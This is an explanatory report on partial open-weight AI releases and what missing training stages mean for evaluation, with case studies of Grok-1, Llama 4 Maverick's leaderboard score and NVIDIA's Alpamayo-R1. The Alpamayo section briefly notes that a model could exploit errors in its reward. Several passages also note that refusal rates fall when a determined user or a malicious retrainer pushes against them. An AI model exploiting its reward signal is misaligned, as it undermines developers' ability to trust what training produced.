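# Partial open-weight releases of AI models and what missing training stages mean for evaluation

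## Training stages, what a release can leave out, and what there is to evaluate

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, so anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish models this way, while other companies offer theirs only as an online service. Open weights suit outside evaluators, such as university groups and government safety institutes, because these evaluators can repeat a test as often as they like and the developer cannot alter the model partway through.

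An open-weight release provides a checkpoint, which is the model's parameters saved at one point in training, not necessarily the end. Developers train a model in several stages, and some publish a checkpoint from before a stage that their paper describes, as NVIDIA did with its driving model Alpamayo-R1. Others remove a function, such as the ability to produce images. Both are partial releases. A test of a partial release measures the released model, which may differ from the version the developer wrote about or sells. How well the results apply to the developer's version depends on what the missing part does.

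### How developers train a model

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open OLMo models, teaches a course on post-training. His *Lecture 5* uses a question that works well as an example at every stage: what is the sum of all primes less than 20? The answer is 77.

Training begins with pretraining. The developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters so that, at each position, the model gives a high probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. This means minimising the average of −log p(next token | text so far). The resulting base model was trained on many examples of prime numbers and sums, but it has only learned to continue text. Both 77 and a second quiz question are plausible continuations of a question about primes.

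In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer keeps the same objective but changes the data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that guess whether a text was in a model's training data, describes this stage as training on prompt-response pairs. For the primes question, the response might list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 and then give the total. After enough such pairs, the model answers questions in the expected form.

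Preference optimisation needs two answers to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. Suppose both answers reach 77, one in two lines and the other after a page of digressions, and a human rater picks the short one. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses a second model, called a reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, after SFT, the developer trains the reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjusts the language model to score highly with it, usually with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. In the primes example, either method changes how the answer is presented but not the arithmetic.

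In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own attempts. Suppose it answers the primes question eight times and two of the answers end in 77. A short program compares each final answer with 77 and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The update makes the two correct attempts more probable and the other six less so, and the developer repeats this over a large set of questions. The training maximises the expected reward, and nobody has to write a good answer for the model to copy. Researchers call this RL with verifiable rewards. A program can't check answers to Lambert's contrasting example, a request to explain opportunity cost, in this way, so a reward model has to score them. RLHF is therefore both a preference method and a form of RL, and Lambert notes that developers now mix the two kinds of reward freely.

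If all eight attempts fail, every reward is zero and the update has no signal to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on RL post-training, concludes that RL is "a sculptor, not a source", meaning that it reshapes attempts the model already makes. Lambert is more cautious and lists as an open question whether RL discovers new capabilities or brings out those already learned in pretraining. The answer matters to anyone who has only the checkpoint from before RL. If RL only improves existing abilities, that checkpoint already has them, but it might succeed in two attempts out of eight where the finished model would succeed in seven.

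### The order of the stages varies

A release that lacks "the last stage" may still include RL. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, does put RL last, after SFT and preference tuning, and trains on roughly 100,000 prompts. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), on a small model from Meta, also ends with RL, but the step before it is distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's outputs.

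Other models end their training with different stages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two models from Swiss public institutions that go through SFT and RL before preference training. The 8-billion-parameter model, but not the 70-billion-parameter one, then receives another round of training to bring its behaviour into line with a published charter of values. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose final stage is distillation from twelve specialist teachers, each trained for its own domain. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of how successive training stages interfere with one another, assumes that safety training comes last, just before deployment.

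An evaluator therefore needs to know which stage is missing. A checkpoint released without its RL stage on mathematics will probably score lower on mathematics, while one released without its safety stage will probably refuse fewer harmful requests but may score about the same on mathematics. It can also be unclear which stage is the last. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, companies rarely run the RLHF pipeline only once, because they keep revising the preference data, safety policies and reward models. A hosted model can therefore keep changing after the paper about it has appeared.

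### What a release may contain

At the Columbia Convening in February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers and practitioners to work out what openness should mean for AI. The resulting paper, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024), divides a model into datasets, code and weights, and separates the model from the system that a company builds around it. The table follows the paper's list and adds a row for functions. The right-hand column gives the consequence for an evaluator.

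| Component | What an outsider cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Base weights | Measure what later training changed, or begin a different post-training from the same point |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Find the stage at which a behaviour appeared |
| Final post-trained weights | Test the model whose scores the developer reports |
| Reward model weights | Repeat the developer's RLHF, or inspect what it rewarded |
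| Pretraining, SFT and preference data | Check whether test questions were in the training data |
| Training and evaluation code, evaluation prompts | Reproduce the developer's scores |
| Functions, such as image output or voice cloning | Test the function, or its misuse |
| The product's system prompt, output settings and filters | Test the product as its users meet it |

Evaluation prompts matter because, as Basdevant and colleagues point out, spacing, punctuation and capital letters can change a model's results considerably. The last row matters most for safety claims. A system prompt is the standing instruction that a company places before every conversation, and a filter is separate software that blocks certain inputs or outputs. Neither is in the weights, so Basdevant and colleagues treat safety measures as a property of the whole system, which testing the model alone cannot establish.

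Few developers publish every stage. Xu and colleagues come close with Apertus 1.5, providing a separate download of the model after each main stage, along with the data and code. Lambert describes Xiaomi's MiMo (April 2025) as one of the few open-weight reasoning models with clear intermediate checkpoints from post-training.

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses "open weights" for weights that anyone can download and run, and "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can replicate, modify or study the model. It describes a spectrum between the two, with NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which come with much but not all of their data, somewhere in the middle. Legal definitions, such as the EU AI Act's, may differ. Whether a release is missing a training stage is a separate question. If a company publishes its final checkpoint but none of its data,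 the release is open-weight and no training stage is missing from it.

Licences also govern what people may do with files they already have. A permissive licence, such as MIT (DeepSeek) or Apache 2.0 (Qwen, gpt-oss), lets anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute the model as long as they keep the notice. A non-commercial licence confines it to research or private use; Meta chose such terms in 2024 for a set of code-completion models. A threshold licence is free for most people but requires large companies to sign a separate agreement. The licences for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open both set the threshold at $20 million in revenue for firms that sell access to the model, according to Lambert. Some licences also prescribe branding or forbid certain uses, and Lambert notes that courts have tested few of these clauses. A university laboratory running a benchmark will seldom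 reach a revenue threshold, but the companies that might host the model for it, or build on it, may well do so.

### Why developers hold things back

Safety is the reason developers state most plainly for leaving something out of a release. Meta's Chameleon models can take in and produce both text and images, but the released versions could produce only text. In *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024), Meta said it was releasing "key components" of the models under a research-only licence. It said that it had tuned these models for safety, that it recognised "that risks remain", and that it was not releasing the image generation model at that time.

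The French laboratory Kyutai similarly withheld part of its speech model, which copies a voice from a ten-second recording. Kyutai (2025) offered hundreds of ready-made voices but withheld the voice embedding model, which is needed for cloning, "to prevent abuse" and ensure that people's voices would be cloned only with their consent. A developer can decide differently for later releases. Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* page says that users of a smaller model from January 2026 can clone a voice from any audio sample if they run the model locally.

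Readiness is another stated reason. Joelle Pineau, then head of Meta's FAIR laboratory, told The Verge in 2023 that how her group released its work depended on "the maturity of the work", and that it kept research to a smaller circle when it did not know what harm might follow. SoylentNews' *Meta's AI research head wants open source licensing to change* reprints part of the interview, in which the journalist paraphrases her as defending Meta's limited openness as a balance between sharing information and the potential costs to its business.

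Competition is harder to document as a motive. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* explains the $20 million threshold as a way to stop rival cloud companies from profiting from Meta's research spending. This is plausible, but it is the newspaper's inference, not a statement by Meta. The expense of preparing, testing and documenting one more checkpoint may also contribute to some omissions, but this too is an inference, since neither Meta nor Kyutai gives it as a reason in these statements.

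### Three things to evaluate

An evaluator of a partial release might study three kinds of model. The released checkpoint is the one outsiders can download. The finished model is the developer's version, with every training stage applied. A further-trained model is one that someone else makes by continuing to train the released checkpoint, and there can be any number of these.

In an invented example, a company releases its model as it was after SFT, and its paper describes a later RL stage. An outside laboratory gives the released checkpoint 100 mathematics problems, generates one answer to each with sampling randomness turned off, and counts 40 correct. That score is exact for this checkpoint on these problems with these settings. If the problems are a random sample from a larger pool, the estimated score for the whole pool has a standard error of about 5 points. The finished model, which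 the laboratory cannot run, solves 70 of the same 100 problems. The laboratory's score is therefore 30 points too low as an estimate for the finished model, and the laboratory cannot work out the size of that gap from its data.

Suppose a tutoring company trains the released checkpoint further with RL and it scores 75, while a hobbyist retrains it to write fiction and its score drops to 25. Nobody could have derived either score from the 40, because each depends on the data, computing power and skill that go into the later training.

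With a safety measure, the error can go in the opposite direction. Suppose the released checkpoint refuses 50 of 100 harmful requests, the finished model refuses 95 after its safety training, and a malicious user retrains the released checkpoint until it refuses 5. An evaluator who treats 50 as the finished model's score makes that model look more dangerous than it is. The released checkpoint looks far too safe if the developer cites the score of 95 to reassure the public about it.

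A released checkpoint can also have more training than the model it was built from. Meta gave Muse Spark Open, published in October 2026, extra safety training because outsiders can modify an open-weight model and deploy it themselves, as Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports. Meta built it from the existing Muse Spark 1.2, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report that draws on SiliconANGLE. In such a case, testing the released model could overstate how often the earlier model refuses requests when run without its filters.

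### Why a capability score is normally a lower bound

Even for the released checkpoint, the score of 40 is only the result of one test, and the model may be capable of more. A model that solves a problem has shown that it can, but a model that fails may only have been hindered by an unfamiliar prompt format, a limit on answer length, or the lack of a calculator. Elicitation is the prompting, sampling, tools or training that an evaluator uses to get the best performance out of a model. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) cites studies in which different prompting, steering and fine-tuning procedures exposed different fractions of what a model could do. If S(M, e) is the score of model M under procedure e, the model's capability is the maximum of S(M, e) over all the procedures that someone could reasonably try. An evaluator tries only a few of them, so the best score found is a lower bound on the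 model's capability.

On the primes question, two of eight answers were correct, so the chance that a single answer is right is 25%. Evaluators often report pass@k instead, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. The standard estimate from n attempts with c correct is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose k items from n. For four answers this gives 1 − 15/70, or 79%, with the same weights and the same question. The higher figure is useful only if there is a way to recognise the right answer among the four. A program can check the answers to a sum, but a driving model can't choose among several attempts at a bend because it gets only one.

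A test score stops being a lower bound on a model's ability if the test is faulty. Test questions that were in the training data, lucky guesses on multiple-choice items and a lenient scoring program can push a score above the model's real ability. A refusal rate is closer to an upper limit. If a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests in ordinary wording, it may refuse a determined user less often, because that user will look for wording that gets through.

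Fine-tuning is a form of elicitation, so evaluating the released checkpoint gives some information about the models that others make from it. The best of those models must be at least as capable as the checkpoint, since anyone can leave the weights unchanged, but the checkpoint's score sets no upper limit on how capable they could be. Treating the score as a lower bound for the finished model requires assuming that the missing stage did not lower performance on the task being tested. That is a reasonable assumption when the missing stage is RL on mathematics and the test is of mathematics. It is less safe when the stage trains refusals, because the model may begin to decline harmless questions that it would otherwise have answered correctly.

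## Grok-1 and Llama 4 Maverick: released weights that were not the model people knew

xAI and Meta each released weights that differed from the model people had been using or reading about. In March 2024, xAI released Grok-1 as it stood after pretraining, while its chatbot ran a version with further training. xAI said which checkpoint it was publishing, so readers could allow for the missing training. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised it with a leaderboard score that a different version had earned, which readers had to work out from the small print.

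### Grok-1 without the chatbot's training

xAI opened its chatbot, Grok, to a limited number of users in the United States in November 2023. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) introduced Grok-1 as the language model behind it and promised "a bit of wit", a rebellious streak and answers to "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. Developers normally add a manner like this after pretraining. According to Weights & Biases' *xAI Launches Grok, a New LLM with Real-Time Knowledge*, xAI fine-tuned Grok-1 with extensive feedback from people and from Grok-0, an earlier model with 33 billion parameters. The chatbot could also draw on current posts from X, Musk's social network.

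On 11 March 2024 Musk wrote that xAI would open source Grok that week, but he did not specify which parts, as The Decoder noted in *Elon Musk's xAI releases Grok-1* (2024). xAI released the weights on 17 March. In *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), it described them as the "raw base model checkpoint" from a pretraining phase that ended in October 2023, and warned that it had not fine-tuned the model for dialogue or any other application. Grok-1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters. Its layers contain eight sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks two for each token, so only about a quarter of the weights are active at a time. xAI put the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but published almost nothing about the training data.

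Anyone could download the model, but few could run it, because all eight experts must be in memory even though the model uses only two for any given token. In *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, the independent researcher Simon Willison put the download at 318 gigabytes and the graphics memory needed at about 320 gigabytes.

Engineers at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, tested the Grok-1 weights soon after the release (Asif, Choi and colleagues, 2024, *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?*). They report that running the model took eight A100 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and that xAI's accompanying code was slow. They therefore tested only three of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice exam questions. They showed the model five solved questions before each one it had to answer (the 5-shot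 format).

| Subject | Grok-1 (314B) | Mixtral 8x7B (47B) | Llama-2 (70B) | OPT (175B) | BLOOM (176B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 44% | 51% | 48% | – | – |
| College mathematics | 41% | 46% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
| High school mathematics | 39.6% | 38.5% | 35.6% | 24.4% | 27% |

Asif and colleagues called the results "underwhelming" for a model that needs so much hardware. The college mathematics and global facts sets contain only 100 questions each, so every score on them has a standard error of about 5 points, and Mixtral's leads of 5 and 7 points could be chance. Still, Grok-1 did not clearly outperform models a fraction of its size in these subjects.

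The results can't confirm or refute the 73% on MMLU that xAI had advertised in November, because that figure covers the whole benchmark. xAI also did not say whether the base model or the tuned one had scored 73%. If all 57 subjects had been run on the released weights with the same five examples, a score close to 73% would have shown that the base model could reach the advertised figure. A much lower score would have suggested that xAI had used a different checkpoint or test procedure.

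The Vector team also measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, in which a model continues a passage and an automatic classifier rates the continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. On a subset of especially difficult prompts, Grok-1 averaged 0.355, close to Mixtral's 0.378 but well above GPT-3.5 (0.255) and GPT-4 (0.222). Asif and colleagues suggested that this "may be intentional", given the rebellious streak in xAI's advertising, but cautioned that Grok-1 was a raw model without the later training stages that often reduce toxicity. That caution is a good reason to doubt the suggestion, because xAI was advertising the chatbot, and the released checkpoint can't contain a personality that xAI trained into the model afterwards. OpenAI had also given GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chat and safety training, so the comparison can't separate differences between the companies' models from the effects of that later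 training.

### What a base model can reveal about a chatbot

The 5-shot format suits a base model because the model can answer without having learned to follow instructions. After five questions, each followed by its answer letter, the most likely continuation of the sixth is another letter. Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining, so if the base model reliably picks the right answer to a factual question, the chatbot built from it probably has that knowledge too. A wrong answer is weaker evidence about the chatbot, which might still answer correctly through better reasoning or by looking the fact up on X.

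The base model's refusal rate on harmful requests can't be used to estimate the chatbot's, because xAI had not yet trained the base model to accept or decline anything. Given a request for instructions on picking a lock, a base model might continue with the instructions, more questions of the same kind, or an indignant reply in the style of an internet forum, depending on what text the request resembles. The chatbot might refuse far more often or, given xAI's promise about spicy questions, comply more readily and more usefully. For the same reason, testing the base model doesn't show how helpful the chatbot was. The safety of the service also depended on instructions and filters outside the weights.

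The toxicity scores are more useful to someone who wants to build on Grok-1. The Decoder expected the released model to be less safety-oriented than comparable models, or not safety-oriented at all, because xAI had not tuned it with human feedback. A company building a product on the weights would start with that model and have to add the safety training itself.

### The score that Meta advertised for Maverick

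The Maverick affair began on the leaderboard LMArena, first called Chatbot Arena and now simply Arena. Visitors to the site type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer model A to model B is 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are the models' scores. A lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64% of the time. The scores measure visitors' preferences, which may depend on an answer's tone or layout as well as its correctness.

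Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) credited Maverick with an excellent ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", and invited readers to download both models that day. The score put Maverick second on the leaderboard, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Researchers then noticed that Meta's documentation described the LMArena version as "optimized for conversationality", which meant that it was not the version Meta had released.

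Meta did not dispute this. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena". Meta has outlined the released Maverick's training as light SFT, then RL, then light DPO, but did not explain in its announcement how the experimental version differed. That version could have come from extra preference training on the released weights or from a separate branch of post-training, and an outsider could not have told which. Unlike Grok-1, Maverick was released with its chat training, but Meta did not release the version that earned the famous score.

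LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, with prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. With LMArena's "style control" setting, which adjusts scores for features such as length and formatting, the experimental Maverick dropped from second place to fifth. Style therefore explains part of its success, though fifth place was still a strong result.

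LMArena then added the version that could be downloaded from Hugging Face, and by 12 April it ranked 32nd. The Decoder advised against reading too much into the ranking, because the score differences between neighbouring models were often marginal and the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Other tests suggest that the released model was respectable. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time of its release, on an index that combines many benchmarks. A developer choosing a model for mathematics or coding might have lost little by relying on Meta's other figures, but someone choosing a chat model because people preferred its answers would have been badly misled. Willison, who had been impressed by the second place, told The Verge that he couldn't even use the model that got the high score.

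Users also complained that Maverick's quality varied between services, and a rumour spread that Meta had trained it on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied the rumour and blamed the uneven quality on hosting services that had not yet set the model up properly. Bad set-ups could well have lowered some early scores, but they can't be the whole explanation, since Meta confirmed that the LMArena entry was a different version.

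### Whether Meta broke the rules

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also promised to update its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that no rule specifically forbade customised versions and that Meta had entered the model under a name ending in "Experimental". But the name did not indicate that the freely available Maverick was a different model.

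LMSYS, the group that started the leaderboard, had written in March 2024 that it would list only models that third parties could use through open weights, a public API or a public service (LMSYS, 2024). The rule did not specify whether "model" meant a model family or an exact set of weights. Maverick met the condition only under the first reading, because the weights Meta released under that name were not the ones visitors had voted on.

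### Privately tested variants

Later that month, a larger study showed how much testing had preceded the release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million LMArena contests, along with others collected from the site between January and March 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They counted 27 anonymous Meta models under test just before Llama 4 appeared, or 43 including those on the separate image leaderboard, against 10 from Google. Developers could see these models' scores privately and did not have to publish them.

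The best of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose a developer enters 27 copies of the same checkpoint, and random variation in the votes gives each score an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points above the true score on average. Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting one checkpoint of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

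LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* contested much of this. It pointed out that the margins of error for the identical checkpoints overlap, so chance could explain the difference in their scores. That is correct, but Singh and colleagues' argument works even if the differences are due to chance, because a developer who can choose between two scores will choose the higher one. LMArena's objection to the estimated size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues' simulation relied on an assumed spread between variants, and their paper reports the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

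LMArena also argued that private testing benefits everyone by helping developers find their best model. That is true if a developer tests ten versions and releases the one people like most. LMArena had given a similar assurance in its first reply, which Willison quotes: "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." Both arguments depend on the tested model and the released model being the same, and with Maverick they were not. New votes would have made the experimental version's score more accurate, but no more relevant to the weights people could download. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so it remains unknown how much of the 1417 score came from tuning for conversation and how much from choosing the variant that scored highest by chance.

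Their paper also describes an experiment in which they fine-tuned a model and raised the share of LMArena data in the training mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from LMArena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. The experiment still shows how a developer could improve one kind of score considerably while leaving the model's other abilities much the same.

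### How the rules changed

LMArena took some time to put its response into its written rules. A version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy* with changes from mid-2025 stated that all developers could test several variants before a release and announced a public list of retired models, but it did not require the tested and released models to be the same. The version of 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires developers who want a score on the day of an early release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they intend to publish. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be retested. Scores from before a release count as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. Developers may still test several variants privately, although Singh and colleagues had recommended limiting the number,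 for example to three at a time, and publishing every score.

Arena's leaderboard also names models more exactly now. Entries from 2026 in its *Leaderboard Changelog* may include a date, a reasoning setting, the number format of the weights or the software that runs the model as an agent. In August 2026 Arena changed an image model's scores to reflect its developer's own service instead of an outside host's. Meta's claimed score of 1417 is still considered dubious. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, treats it as marketing, to be read separately from the benchmark results in Meta's model card.

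### What a score needs to state

A name such as "Grok-1" or "Maverick" can cover several checkpoints, so a reported score should identify the files that were tested. The most exact identifier is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing a single parameter changes the hash, so two people whose hashes match can be confident that they have the same weights. xAI's torrent link for the Grok-1 weights contains a hash that identifies the files. If Meta had published a hash of the experimental Maverick next to its score of 1417, anyone who downloaded the released model could have seen that it was different. Converting the weights to a more compact number format also changes the hash, even if the model behaves almost as before, so the format should be reported with the score and the hash.

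A hash does not show how the developer trained the model, so the report also needs to name the training stage, for example "base model after pretraining" or "after SFT, RL and DPO, with extra preference training for chat". Naming the stage would have made clear whether xAI's 73% came from the base model.

The same weights can also produce different scores under different test conditions, so the report needs the complete prompt, including any system prompt and worked examples. It also needs the maximum answer length, the number of attempts and sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. xAI did this fairly well in 2023, giving the number of examples for each benchmark and a temperature of 0.1 for a Hungarian school-leaving exam that it graded by hand.

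An evaluation report should also state the scoring method. The Decoder reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", Scout's score on the company's index rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50. Scout's weights had not changed, but it had previously lost points for how it phrased its answers.

Outsiders can't compute the hash of a model that stays on its developer's servers, so for early releases Arena has to rely on the developer's written confirmation. For an open-weight model, an evaluator can download and test the published files, so the score applies to the same weights that everyone else can download.

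## Alpamayo-R1: what NVIDIA published and what it held back

Alpamayo-R1 is a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. It takes in camera images, writes a short explanation of what the car should do next, and outputs a path for the following 6.4 seconds. In December 2025 NVIDIA published a version that had gone through SFT but not RL. The difference between the released and withheld versions is easier to study than for Grok-1 or Maverick because NVIDIA's paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (Cao, Che and colleagues, 2025), scores a model before and after RL on the same measures. However, that model had only 0.5 billion parameters, and the one NVIDIA released has about 10 billion.

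### How the model drives

The model card released with the weights, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), lists two parts of the model. The 8.2-billion-parameter backbone comes from Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that takes images and text and produces text. The 2.3-billion-parameter action expert turns the backbone's internal state into a path for the car. The released version takes as input four frames from each of four cameras, covering the last 0.4 seconds, and the car's own recent movement.

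The model writes its explanation first, then produces a path that depends on it. At roadworks, for example, it might write that the car is nudging right to avoid construction barriers. The path has 64 points, a tenth of a second apart. For each point the model predicts an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the car is turning), and standard equations of motion convert these into positions. Cao and colleagues found that training the model directly on positions made it sensitive to sensor noise.

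During training, the backbone learns to generate the path as 128 tokens, two for each point. Generating them one by one would be too slow in a moving car, so the action expert produces the path there instead. It uses flow matching, which starts from random noise and refines the whole path in a few steps. On one NVIDIA graphics processor, the model took 99 milliseconds with the action expert and 312 with path tokens. Generating about 40 tokens of explanation took 70 of the 99 milliseconds. The path tokens are still useful for training because RL requires the probability of each output, and the backbone assigns a probability to every token.

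### Teaching it to act and to explain

The first of the three training stages teaches Cosmos-Reason, which can describe a street but cannot steer, to output driving actions. NVIDIA trained it to predict the paths that human drivers took, using 80,000 hours of driving data from 25 countries.

The second stage is SFT on explanations. Cao and colleagues built Chain of Causation, a dataset of 700,000 video segments, each with a written reason for what the driver did. The labeller first finds the moment just before the driver changes speed or direction. Causes must come from the two seconds before that moment, so the explanation can't refer to something that hasn't happened yet. The labeller then picks at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list of 15, such as yielding or changing lane, and writes a sentence or two linking cause and decision. AI models such as GPT-5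 did most of this work, and people verified roughly a tenth of the data.

Cao and colleagues give four reasons for not stopping after SFT. First, the automatic labels contain mistakes about cause and effect, which the model can learn. Second, the model may memorise common explanations and then fail in unfamiliar situations. Third, predicting the next word doesn't force the text to match the picture. In one example, the SFT model described an ordinary drive behind a red car and overlooked the construction barriers ahead. Fourth, nothing in SFT requires the path to follow the text. In another example, the model wrote that the car would stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but the path it produced ended at the stop.

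The Alpamayo-R1 paper also points to a mismatch between SFT and actual use. During SFT, the model always continues from a correct example, but on the road it continues from its own output, including its mistakes. RL trains the model on its own output.

### The RL objective

For the third stage, Cao and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL method that compares several attempts at the same problem. The model sees one traffic situation and produces a group of attempts, each with an explanation and a path. Training then minimises this quantity:

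L(θ) = −E[ exp(βAᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βAⱼ) · ( log π_θ(τᵢ) − λ_KL · KL[π_θ(τᵢ) ‖ π_ref(τᵢ)] ) ], with Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Here θ is the model's parameters, τᵢ is attempt number i, and π_θ(τᵢ) is the probability the current model gives that attempt. Each attempt earns a reward rᵢ, and r̄ is the group's average reward. The advantage Aᵢ is therefore positive for an attempt that scores above this average. E is an average over the attempts the model samples. Training minimises L, so the minus sign is needed to make good attempts more probable.

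The fraction gives each attempt a weight, and the weights in a group add up to 1. A larger β shifts more of the weight to the best attempt. If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, then with β = 1 the successful attempt gets a weight of 0.48 and the others get 0.17 each. With β = 3, it gets 0.87 and the others get 0.04 each. In the more common form of GRPO, below-average attempts get a negative weight, so the update directly makes them less likely. Here every weight is positive, and a poor attempt becomes less likely only because better ones get larger weights.

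The last term is the usual penalty for moving too far from a reference model, π_ref, which is typically the SFT model. KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and λ_KL sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could learn to exploit errors in the reward and lose what it learned earlier. The paper explains what β and λ_KL do but doesn't give their values.

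RL takes a lot of compute because every update requires new attempts and new grading. Cao and colleagues therefore chose situations where the model's ranking of its attempts differed most from the rewards, then added a similar number of randomly chosen ones.

### The three rewards

One reward grades the explanation. A large reasoning model, called the critic, receives the latest camera images, the dataset's explanation and the new one. It gives 5 points if the behaviour and causes fully agree with the dataset, 3 if the behaviour is roughly right but the reasoning is incomplete or slightly wrong, and 0 if the new explanation is unrelated or contradicts the dataset's. Cao and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1 and Cosmos-Reason as examples of suitable critics, and argue that such models can judge explanations reliably even if they would struggle to write them. But the score measures agreement with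 a reference explanation, usually written by another AI model, so a correct explanation that cites a different cause could lose points.

Another reward checks whether the path matches the explanation. In the stop-sign example, suppose the model writes that the car will slow down, stop at the sign and then accelerate straight ahead, but the path brings the car to a halt after three seconds and leaves it there. One program reads the speed decisions (decelerate, stop and accelerate) and the steering decision (go straight) from the text. A second program translates the path into meta-actions, which are simple labels for movements such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left". It finds a deceleration, a stop and no steering. The reward is 1 only if both speed and steering match, so this attempt gets 0 because the acceleration is missing. With the same text, a path that moved off again would get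 1. If the text were too vague to contain a recognisable decision, the reward would be 0 whatever the path.

This rule is easy to compute, but it doesn't test whether the decision was good. If the model outputs an explanation for moving right and the car then hits a parked van on the right, the rule still counts the two as consistent. A match also doesn't prove that the explanation caused the path, since the model could have produced them separately.

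The remaining reward, which concerns the path itself, adds up the squared distance from the human driver's path, a collision term, and the jerk, which measures how abruptly the acceleration changes. All three terms grow as the driving gets worse, so their coefficients must be negative for the sum to work as a reward.

### The gains that NVIDIA reported

Cao and colleagues tested RL on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, adding the rewards one at a time. The table gives their results for the most likely of six attempts. Path error is the average distance between the predicted path and the human driver's. The last column is the share of cases in which the car came too close to another road user.

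| Training | Path error | Explanation (0–5) | Consistency (0–1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| SFT, then RL on explanations | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| The same, plus consistency reward | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| The same, plus safety reward | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

According to the abstract, reinforcement learning improves reasoning quality by 45% and consistency by 37%. Both figures compare the supervised fine-tuned model with the version trained on two rewards. Reasoning quality rose from 3.1 to 4.5, and consistency rose from 0.62 to 0.85. The version trained on all three rewards had smaller gains of 42% and 34%, but it had by far the fewest close encounters.

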